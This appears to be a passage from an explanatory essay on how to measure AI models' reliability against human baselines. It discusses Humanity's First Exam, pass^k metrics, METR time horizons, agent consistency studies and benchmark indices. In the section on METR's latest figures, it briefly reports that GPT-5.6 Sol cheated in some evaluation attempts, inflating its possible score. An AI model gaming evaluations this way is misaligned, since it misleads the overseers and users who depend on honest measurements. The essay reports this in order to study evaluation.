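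Säuberli and colleagues reduced this problem by recording the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, rather than just whether its answer was right. They tested 18 freely available models on Cambridge reading questions and on US school tests in reading, history and economics. The correlation between this probability and the share of students who answered correctly was 0.32 to 0.56 on the lowest of the four Cambridge levels, and generally weaker on the other levels and tests. On some history questions for fourth-graders, a related comparison gave negative correlations, meaning that models tended to be more confident on questions that children of average ability were more likely to get wrong. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, but the largest had only 72 billion parameters and predates today's leading systems.

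One possible remedy is to have a model take a test as a student of a given level would. When Li and colleagues told models to act as weak students, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. The models were also poor at estimating which questions students find hard. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the real difficulties at 0.34 on average, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that the newer GPT-5.4 still tended to underestimate difficulty.

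A model's difficulty estimates also barely predicted its own mistakes. When a model got one question wrong and another right, it had rated the one it missed as harder only 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Building a test from elementary failures

Exams are poorly suited to finding elementary failures, because a question that every candidate can answer does not help to rank the candidates. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google released in November 2026, consists of such questions. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

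Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, started from social media posts about simple mistakes by leading models and sorted the skills involved into 23 types. They then wrote new questions and kept those that met three conditions:

- The question tested only one skill.
- At least one of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, failed it in at least one of four attempts.
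- Reviewers judged that the task was simple, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a failure by a leading model would seem absurd.

This produced 321 questions. For each one, the researchers wrote four variants that changed details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, but kept the task equally difficult. They kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. They were able to complete this "family" of variants for 315 of the questions.

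Four people then answered the original question in each family, using only pen and paper or a plain notepad. They answered 80.3% correctly and took a median of 1.5 minutes per question. The researchers removed 64 families because fewer than three of the four people answered correctly, and another 115 because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or similar faults. They also dropped one variant from each remaining family. The final test has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and 58% of the questions include an image.

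People answered 90.8% of the remaining original questions correctly. This figure is inflated because the researchers had already removed every question that people often got wrong. Even so, 12 of the 18 models in the main comparison scored higher on single attempts. The test therefore contains questions that are easy for people, but the best models usually answer them correctly too.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

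A score for single attempts does not show whether a model fails a few questions every time or many questions occasionally. Two other measures help to separate these cases: pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, as in the ten-attempt programming ratings, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If a model has the same chance p of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

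pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.95 and k = 4, pass@4 is 99.999% and pass^4 is 81%.

Researchers do not know p, so Kelly and colleagues ran every question n = 6 times and counted the number of correct answers, c. They then calculated what would happen if they picked k of the six attempts at random:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If a model answers a question correctly in five of six attempts, its pass@1 is 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four of those attempts include at least one success. But pass^4 requires all four attempts to succeed, and only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four exclude the failure, so its pass^4 is 33%.

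The strictest measure is family pass^4, which requires a model to succeed on four attempts at each of a family's four questions. It is the product of the four questions' pass^4 values. If a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth in five of six attempts, 96% of its attempts are correct, but its family pass^4 is 33%.

The table shows results for nine of the 18 models, each at the highest reasoning setting tested.

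| Model | Single attempts (pass@1) | Four attempts at one question (pass^4) | All 16 attempts in a family | All 16, mathematics and algorithms | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
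| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 81.7% | 56.8% | 76.8% | 42.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

Every model solved at least one question in nearly every family, so few of these failures come from a complete lack of the skill. Small differences on single attempts become large when every attempt must succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points on single attempts and by 29.4 points on whole families. Refusals account for a small part of that gap. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer in 1.6% of its attempts, and counting those as correct would raise its family score to 67.4%.

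GPT-6.2 Astra's score drops only from 97.8% to 92.4% because the model nearly always fails the same few questions. If its errors were spread evenly, it would complete 0.978^16, or 70%, of the families. Its pass@4 is 97.9%, barely higher than its score for single attempts, so asking again would rarely help. For GPT-6 Luna, pass@4 is 85.4% and pass^4 is 60.9%, which means that the result often changes from one attempt to the next. These two patterns of error call for different precautions and lead to different forecasts of repeated success.

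No one has measured family pass^4 for people. If a person had a 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, they would get all four questions in a family right 68% of the time, even with one attempt at each. The results therefore do not show that the best models are less consistent than people.

### What people and models get wrong

The better evidence of non-human performance is that different questions are hard for people and for models. Kelly and colleagues compared people and models on 19 narrow types of question and found a correlation of −0.64, so the types that were harder for people tended to be easier for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people.

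With only 19 types, the 95% range for this correlation is roughly −0.85 to −0.25. The human results also cover all 315 original questions, while the model results cover only the 136 that remained. However, the five models used to select the questions showed the same order for the broader categories across all 315.

The researchers kept only questions that some model had failed, which may have produced part of the negative correlation. Models are strong at logic, so a logic question probably had to be unusually tricky to qualify, and tricky questions are harder for people too. In vision, where models are weaker, a simple question could qualify. The correlation might therefore be closer to zero, or even positive, for a random sample of everyday questions.

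A comparison within the final test is less open to this objection. If people and models found the same questions hard, models should do best on the questions that all four people solved. Models averaged 89% on those questions and 93% on the questions that one person missed. The difference is small, but it does not support the usual assumption that a model is more likely to answer a question correctly if more people can.

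About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from visual errors, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Longer reasoning does little to fix these errors. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from its low to its high reasoning setting raised its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and algorithms, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

Models also made some mistakes that people make. In about 8% of their wrong answers, models gave the standard solution to a familiar puzzle even though a detail had been changed, or accepted a false assumption in the question. When a question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people also answered with the name of a real treaty.

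### Near-copies and the selection of questions

A model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on near-copies of that question. A teacher, by contrast, expects a pupil who counts the mugs correctly in one picture to manage a similar picture. Gemini 4 Carbon passed all 16 attempts in 80.5% of the families of four near-copies, compared with the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four questions were unrelated. Among the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions.

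Different models often fail the same question, so the failures are not random. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three questions combined. The variant is hard for models in general, and it may also be harder for people. The researchers checked that its wording was clear, but they asked people to answer only the original question in each family.

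The test's main limitation is that its questions were selected because models failed them. Suppose models have a 5% chance of failing a question on each attempt. In 20 attempts (four by each of five models), the chance of at least one failure is 64%. For a question with a 0.1% failure rate, that chance is only 2%. The first question is therefore about 30 times as likely to be selected, and a model's error rate on this test is likely to be much higher than on ordinary questions that seem equally difficult.

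Sixteen of the 18 models in the table came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so they were not used for selection. That makes the test fairer to them than KataGo's games against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. But newer models may share weaknesses with older ones, especially those from the same developer. The results show that models still make elementary mistakes, and what kind, but not how often a user will encounter them.

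### The case against human tests for AI

Sühr and colleagues' main evidence against giving AI systems human tests concerns personality. They gave GPT-4 a standard questionnaire 100 times and treated the results like the answers of 100 people. One statement, which describes the respondent as inventive, is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers to this statement but 6% of the variation in GPT-4's, and no other personality trait explained much more of the variation in GPT-4's answers.

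Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating repeated runs of one model as a population is questionable. They also had to leave out 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) avoids the first problem by comparing 56 different models with 20,993 people.

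Researchers used pairs of opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". People who agree with one usually disagree with the other, but models that gave high ratings to one kind of statement tended to give high ratings to its opposite too. Across five personality traits, the correlations between the two kinds of ratings ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for models. The tendency to rate opposite statements similarly explained 81–90% of the differences between models, but only 9–16% of those between people. More capable models showed less of this tendency, though still more than the average person.

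It is easier to object to giving models a questionnaire than an exam, because a model that agrees with everything can produce a personality profile but not correct answers in algebra. The objection to exams rests on the weak match between what people and models find difficult, and on what people infer from a pass. Sühr and colleagues mention GPT-4's success on the US bar exam, and a judge who penalised three lawyers for citing court cases invented by an AI system. A person who passes the bar exam seldom needs a separate test of whether they invent cases.

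Jo and Wilson give a more general reason why scores may not transfer. The oldest theory of testing treats a score as the sum of a person's true ability and a random error. The errors average out over many tests. A model's performance also shifts systematically with the wording of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding conversation:

score = true ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

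Repeating a question in the same words removes only the random error. For example, the 15 models would have appeared to lack the skill on a test that used only the variant they failed, but to have it on a test that used any of the other three. Jo and Wilson still call human theories of testing reasonable starting points, and their own approach estimates ability across a range of natural wordings.

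Measurement invariance is also hard to achieve when comparing groups of people. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites an analysis in which a widely used index of human values did not meet this standard across countries. The index's creator rejects the strict form of the requirement. A critic who demands strict invariance before comparing people with AI would also have to give up many comparisons between human groups.

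A test designed for AI can also fail to measure anything useful. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) built a questionnaire from the behaviour of language models instead of human personality theory. The models' answers were stable and fell into five clear dimensions, but for four of them the answers did not predict how people perceived a model's behaviour or objective measures of that behaviour. This failure may come from asking models to describe themselves, which a test of skills would not do.

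### Comparing people and AI on the work itself

The objections are weakest when the test is a sample of the work someone wants done. Jo and Wilson give the example of an algorithm that detects a rare disease. It is useful if it finds the disease when it is present and avoids false alarms among the patients it will be used on, whether or not it resembles a doctor in any other way.

Suppose a library needs 100,000 handwritten catalogue cards typed up. It gives a random sample of 500 cards to a clerk and to a language model, and the clerk misreads ten while the model misreads six. The library can expect the model to make fewer errors on the remaining cards, without assuming that the two find the same cards hard or share a single reading ability. It still needs to look at the errors, because six wrong shelf numbers could cause more trouble than ten misspelt titles. It would also need to test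 the model on a new sample before giving it a different collection. It might reasonably trust the clerk with a new collection without another test, if people find it no harder to read.

In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish "human-level" performance, which matches people's accuracy, from "human-like" performance, which includes similar errors and uncertainty. The library needs only human-level performance. The researchers say that copying human errors could be harmful in mathematical proofs or computer programs. But someone who works closely with an AI system also benefits from human-like performance, because a partner that reasons in familiar ways is easier to predict.

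Human answers are also the right standard for some judgements that have no independently correct answer, such as whether a remark is supportive or a joke is in poor taste. Existing tests often lack human answers. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people to judge examples from nine AI benchmarks, and on average people agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark about supportive language, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing, so a model with a perfect score would disagree with people more often than not.

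A professional exam falls between a sample of work and a measure of a hidden trait. A medical licensing exam tests knowledge that doctors use, but it leaves out abilities that examiners can assume in anyone who has reached medical school, such as counting the tablets in a photograph. An employer who wants to use a model for a doctor's tasks has to test those abilities separately and report the results for each type of task, so that a high exam score does not hide a failure to count.

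## Forecasting reliability from human task times and average scores

An employer who has tested a model on a sample of tasks must still predict how it will perform on longer tasks and when it repeats a task many times. The best-known scale for such forecasts measures tasks by how long people take to do them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

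A chess rating compares a program's results with people's, while a time horizon compares a model's results with how long people took on the same tasks. The time horizon is therefore useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

### Timing the tasks

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are timed using contractors with about five years' experience on average, who get much the same instructions and tools as the AI and try to finish as quickly as possible. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026),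 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 29% of the tasks have no usable human time, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

Both the timings and the estimates are rough. METR (2026) calculates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. The contractors also start with no background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. Someone who knew the code might finish it much sooner.

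### From success rates to a horizon

Each model attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. METR then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The number β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Elo formula again, with the logarithm of the task's length in place of the opponent's rating. Solving it for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

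horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, the term in brackets is 1/4. In *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two figures imply a β of about 0.8. Doubling a task's length then lowers GPT-5's chances about as much as raising a chess opponent's rating by 100 points lowers a player's chances. The curve gives GPT-5 a 39% chance of completing a four-hour task.

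The 50% and 80% horizons both come from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, so results on short tasks affect the estimate for long ones. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

A model with strictly better results got a lower headline figure. The curve puts a strong model's success rate on very short tasks at almost 100%, so even a few failures there fit it badly. Fitting these failures flattens the curve, which raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks. Occasional failures on elementary tasks can therefore lengthen a model's 50% horizon. People also fail trivial tasks, perhaps once in 100 to 200 attempts according to research that METR mentions, so a few such failures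 don't by themselves indicate non-human performance.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 models. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian's curve, which allows for this flat stretch, predicted results on unseen tasks better than a standard curve.

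### METR's latest figures and their limits

In March 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026 Claude Mythos had reached about 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. METR has since added much longer tasks to the test, and it published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

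The same update included tasks that a program cannot mark automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A model's time horizon can depend heavily on how METR scores its attempts. METR (2026) found this for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated in some of them. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that difference equals over 16 months of progress. Language models' chess ratings also depend on how illegal moves are penalized.

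METR (2026) published a list of other limitations in January, written by one of the measure's main authors:

- **What the hours mean.** The horizon describes how much human work a model can replace, not how long it can run unattended. Models usually finish much faster than people.
- **Precision.** Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.
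- **Type of work.** Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve using a computer by sight, partly because models perceive the screen poorly.
- **Delegation.** Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, so a 50% horizon of five hours does not mean that people can hand over all tasks shorter than that.

METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

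### A constant rate of failure

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) describes a simple method, proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord, for estimating a model's horizon at higher success rates from its 50% horizon. The method assumes that a task consists of n steps, that the model has the same chance p of getting each one right, and that a single uncorrected mistake ruins the whole task. The model then completes the task with probability p^n.

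If the number of steps is proportional to the time a person needs, the chance of success halves with every additional h hours:

chance of success = (1/2)^(t/h)

A model with a 16-hour horizon would then complete 25% of 32-hour tasks and 12.5% of 48-hour tasks. Turning the formula around gives the horizon for any success rate:

horizon at p = h × log₂(1/p)

Since log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. The table applies this rule to a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. For comparison, the last column uses METR's type of curve with an 80% horizon one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon, a typical ratio for recent models.

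| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |

Both columns suggest that a model that completes half of two-day tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a few minutes. The exact task length depends on the choice of curve, because no one has measured reliability at that level.

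Recent models do not fit the constant rate exactly. Mineault and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was about 0.3 times the 50% horizon for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, close to Ord's prediction, but only about 0.2 times for GPT-4 and later models up to Mythos. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, whereas a constant rate would have given 44 minutes.

### Whether people repair their mistakes

For the people in METR's original study, the ratio was only 0.04. Mineault and colleagues interpret this low ratio as a strength. It means that the risk of failure is high at first and then falls, so people who get through the early part of a task are likely to finish it. Mineault and colleagues attribute this pattern to people's ability to monitor their own work, learn during a task and change their approach after a mistake.

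Replacing t/h with (t/h)^k gives a slightly more general formula, in which the failure rate falls over time when k is below 1. The ratios of 0.2 and 0.04 correspond to k values of about 0.70 and 0.35.

| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Constant failure rate | Recent models (ratio 0.2) | People (ratio 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 93% | 87% | 73% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
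| Four times | 6% | 16% | 32% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 3% | 21% |

People succeed more often than a constant failure rate would predict on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and less often on shorter ones. If a person and a model have the same 50% horizon, these curves predict that the model will be more reliable on short tasks and the person on very long ones.

However, the ratios are weak evidence that people repair their mistakes, because differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose a system never corrects anything and fails at a constant rate within each task. On half the tasks its chance of success halves every hour, and on the other half it halves every 16 hours. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 3 hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes. The ratio is 0.22, almost the same as for recent models. The failure rate seems to fall because most of the long tasks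 the system completes are the easier kind.

The human figure is also questionable because METR reports that its contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. If some of them gave up or had technical trouble on short tasks, the measured human success rate on those tasks would be too low, which would reduce the ratio even if they repaired no mistakes.

In a more direct example, Mineault and colleagues asked several leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising three chess endgames in which one move gives checkmate. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, but usually included impossible positions. In one, Black was already in check although it was White's turn. Claude Code, a programming tool that runs a Claude model, could have checked the positions with a chess library already in its program, but it kept using a method that had failed several times.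 Mineault and colleagues expect that a novice programmer would at least have checked that the page served its purpose.

That is one task, and newer models may handle it. A fairer test would be to plant the same mistake halfway through a task for both people and models, then record how many notice it and how many fix it. Until someone does this, the claim that people recover from errors better than models is plausible but rests mostly on psychological research about people alone.

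### Two systems that succeed 95% of the time

The time horizon predicts the average success rate over many tasks. Whether a system will succeed at a particular task again tomorrow depends on how its failures are distributed. For example, of two systems that both succeed 95% of the time, one might have an independent 5% chance of failing on every run, while the other always fails on the same 5% of tasks and never on the rest.

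| | Independent failures | Failures on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One run of a random task succeeds | 95% | 95% |
| All 20 runs of a random task succeed | 36% | 95% |
| One run each of 20 random tasks, all succeed | 36% | 36% |
| At least one of two runs of a random task succeeds | 99.75% | 95% |
| Two runs of a random task give different results | 9.5% | 0% |

The first system has a 0.95^20, or 36%, chance of completing 20 runs in a row, whether or not they are runs of the same task. The second system gets the same result each time it runs a task, so if it succeeds once, it will succeed all 20 times. Pass^k measures this difference between the systems. The average is enough to forecast the third row of the table, where every task is new, but not the rows with repeated tasks.

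A system that always fails the same tasks is easier to supervise than one that fails different tasks each time, if the tasks recur and someone can recognise a wrong result. Suppose an office runs the same 100 tasks every day. If the system always fails the same five, the office can find them by checking all the results once and give those tasks to a person from then on. If it makes about five mistakes a day on different tasks, someone has to keep checking all 100.

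On new tasks, the first system may be easier to supervise. Running each task twice and comparing the results would expose nearly all its mistakes, since both runs fail only 0.25% of the time. The second system would give the same wrong answer twice, which might make a supervisor more confident in it. The second system's advantage depends on knowing in advance which 5% of tasks it will get wrong.

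Real models fall between these extremes. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at the mixed tasks, allowing a second attempt would raise its overall success rate from 50% to 58%. If it had the same 50% chance on every task and its failures were independent, a second attempt would raise the rate to 75%.

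Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 models. If human time determined a model's chance of success and the runs were independent, all of a model's runs on a task would have the same result about 60% of the time. They actually did 83% of the time. Whether a given model can do a task therefore depends heavily on factors other than the task's length, and a few trial runs of the task would improve the forecast considerably.

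### Measuring an agent's reliability directly

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, using tools and taking actions over several steps. They attempted 165 tasks that required web browsing, working with files and reasoning, and 26 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight booking or issuing a refund.

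The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as the names and formats of data. They used the results to calculate twelve measures in four groups.

**Consistency** is how similar repeated runs are. The measure for task success is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Of the two imaginary systems, the one with independent failures would score about 0.81 over many runs, and the one that fails on the same tasks would score 1. Other measures compare the actions an agent takes and the time and money it uses across runs.

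**Robustness** is the fraction of an agent's accuracy that remains after a change in conditions. If an agent completes 80% of tasks normally and 60% with reworded instructions, its robustness to rewording is 0.75.

**Predictability** is how well an agent's confidence matches its results. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish calibration from discrimination. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the failures. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. A supervisor who wants to find the 5% of tasks an agent failed needs good discrimination.

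**Safety** covers how often an agent breaks rules, for example by charging the wrong amount, and how serious the consequences are. The researchers report it separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Reliability, averaged across the first three groups, improved much less than accuracy over the 24 months. It rose moderately on the customer service tasks and barely at all on the general ones. Consistency remained low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from one run to the next because they can solve a problem in more ways. Agents usually took similar types of action each time, but in a different order.

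Models coped well with broken tools and changed data formats. Many had more trouble with reworded instructions, although the newest models generally handled them a little better. This combination would be unusual in a person, since a clerk who can work around a computer fault would normally understand both "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan".

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination did not improve on the general tasks and got worse in some of the newest models. Users could therefore trust a recent model's overall level of confidence more than its ability to identify which answers were wrong.

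With only 26 customer service tasks, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The study began with 50 such tasks but excluded 24 that contained errors. Removing them made almost every agent look more predictable, because the faulty marking had counted some confident correct answers as wrong. The study also tested no people, so it does not show that the agents were less consistent than human workers.

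The overall score also depends partly on accuracy. Its measure of predictability is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result. An agent that is always 100% confident scores 0.60 if it succeeds on 60% of the tasks and 0.95 if it succeeds on 95%, even though its confidence is no better at identifying which tasks it will fail. Since greater accuracy tends to raise the score, it is more notable that reliability improved only slightly.

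### Knowing the average but not the weak spots

A user who knows an AI system's true average score may still be unable to tell which tasks it will get wrong. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) uses economic theory to work out when such a user should rely on the system.

In the model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI knows the correct answers at scattered points. Between two of these points it estimates the answer from those on either side. The expected squared error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them:

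error = (distance to the left point × distance to the right point) / length of the gap

The average error across a gap is one-sixth of the gap's length. The user gains 1 − error/q from using the AI and 0 from not using it. A small q means mistakes are harmful or hard to check.

Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose supports stand for what the AI knows. Half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, so the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average length of the span they are on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If known points are scattered completely at random, the average gap around a user's task is twice the average of all the gaps.

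Suppose q is 1, which means that the user can accept an average span of up to 6 metres. The benefits can then be calculated for users with different information:

| What the user knows | Tasks given to the AI | Average benefit per task |
|---|---|---|
| The average span (5 metres) | All | −0.13, though the user expects +0.17 |
| The average span as experienced (6.8 metres) | None | 0 |
| The error at every point | 43% | +0.24 |

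The third user gives the AI all the tasks on short spans and the tasks near the supports of long spans. The AI is the same in every row, but it harms the first user and benefits the third. Gans also shows that learning where a system is reliable can take a long time when tasks vary in many ways.

Doubling the number of supports reduces the spans to 1 and 4 metres and the experienced average to 3.4. A user who knows only that average can now rely on the AI for every task and gain 0.43 per task. However, 80% of the tasks still fall in the longer spans, where errors are still four times as large on average as in the shorter ones. A better model can therefore become worth using for every task while remaining as uneven, relative to its average, as before.

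The first user goes wrong by giving every span equal weight. A benchmark that tests each skill equally could mislead in the same way if most real tasks need the weaker skills. One that samples the user's own tasks would give the right average but still wouldn't show where the errors are.

Gans does not fit this theoretical model to data from any AI system. The model also assumes that errors come from gaps in knowledge. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) found another pattern in small neural networks trained on an artificial prediction task. Their average error was tiny, but on some constructed inputs they assigned about a quarter of the probability to the wrong outcomes. They also tended to misclassify inputs close to the boundary between two categories. A user of such a system would need to know where the boundaries are, as well as which topics the training data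 covered.

### Forecasts that rising capability supports

Reliability does improve with capability when the task stays the same. Between GPT-4 and Mythos, the 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours. The ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons barely changed, so the 80% horizon must have grown by a similar factor. If success rates follow METR's type of curve, Mythos should succeed about 99% of the time on a four-minute task that GPT-4 completed half the time. That figure is an extrapolation and ignores occasional failures on easy tasks, but the improvement is clear. Rabanser and colleagues also found that newer agents broke fewer rules and that reasoning models were generally more reliable than others.

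This supports forecasting that the next model will succeed more often on software tasks of a given length whose results a program can check. Forecasters have recently been more likely to underestimate than overestimate such progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she wrote that this already seemed much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 95% range for that model was 5.3 to 66 hours, so the trend over many models is a better basis for a forecast than any one model's horizon.

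The same trend is a poor guide to other kinds of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which uses a different index of ability, and not from METR's measurements. But models also fell short when Epoch AI tested six of them directly on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (November 2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general ability, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

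Forecasting how reliably a model will do repeated work requires results from repeated runs of the same tasks. If a model has completed a task 20 times out of 20, and the conditions stay the same, the chance of failure on the next run is probably below 14%, since a higher failure rate would produce that streak less than 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 successes in a row. Neither forecast would cover an opponent searching for faults, as KataGo's did, or a new version of the model that fails on different tasks.

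## Ways to report ability without assuming human mistakes

Running a model on a task repeatedly is the best way to predict whether it will succeed at that task again, but nobody can run every model on every task. People choosing between models also need a summary that covers tasks the models have not attempted. A scale of human skill provides such a summary only if the same tasks are hard for models and people. Several newer methods avoid that assumption, and the simplest still produces a single number.

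### One index for many benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank the models they have in common, and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, because models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test.

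The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns this agreement into a scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The same curve underlies Elo ratings and exam scores, with an opponent or a question in place of a whole benchmark. The fitting procedure estimates every C, D and α together from the published scores. Readers can therefore compare two models that took different tests, if enough other models' scores link those tests.

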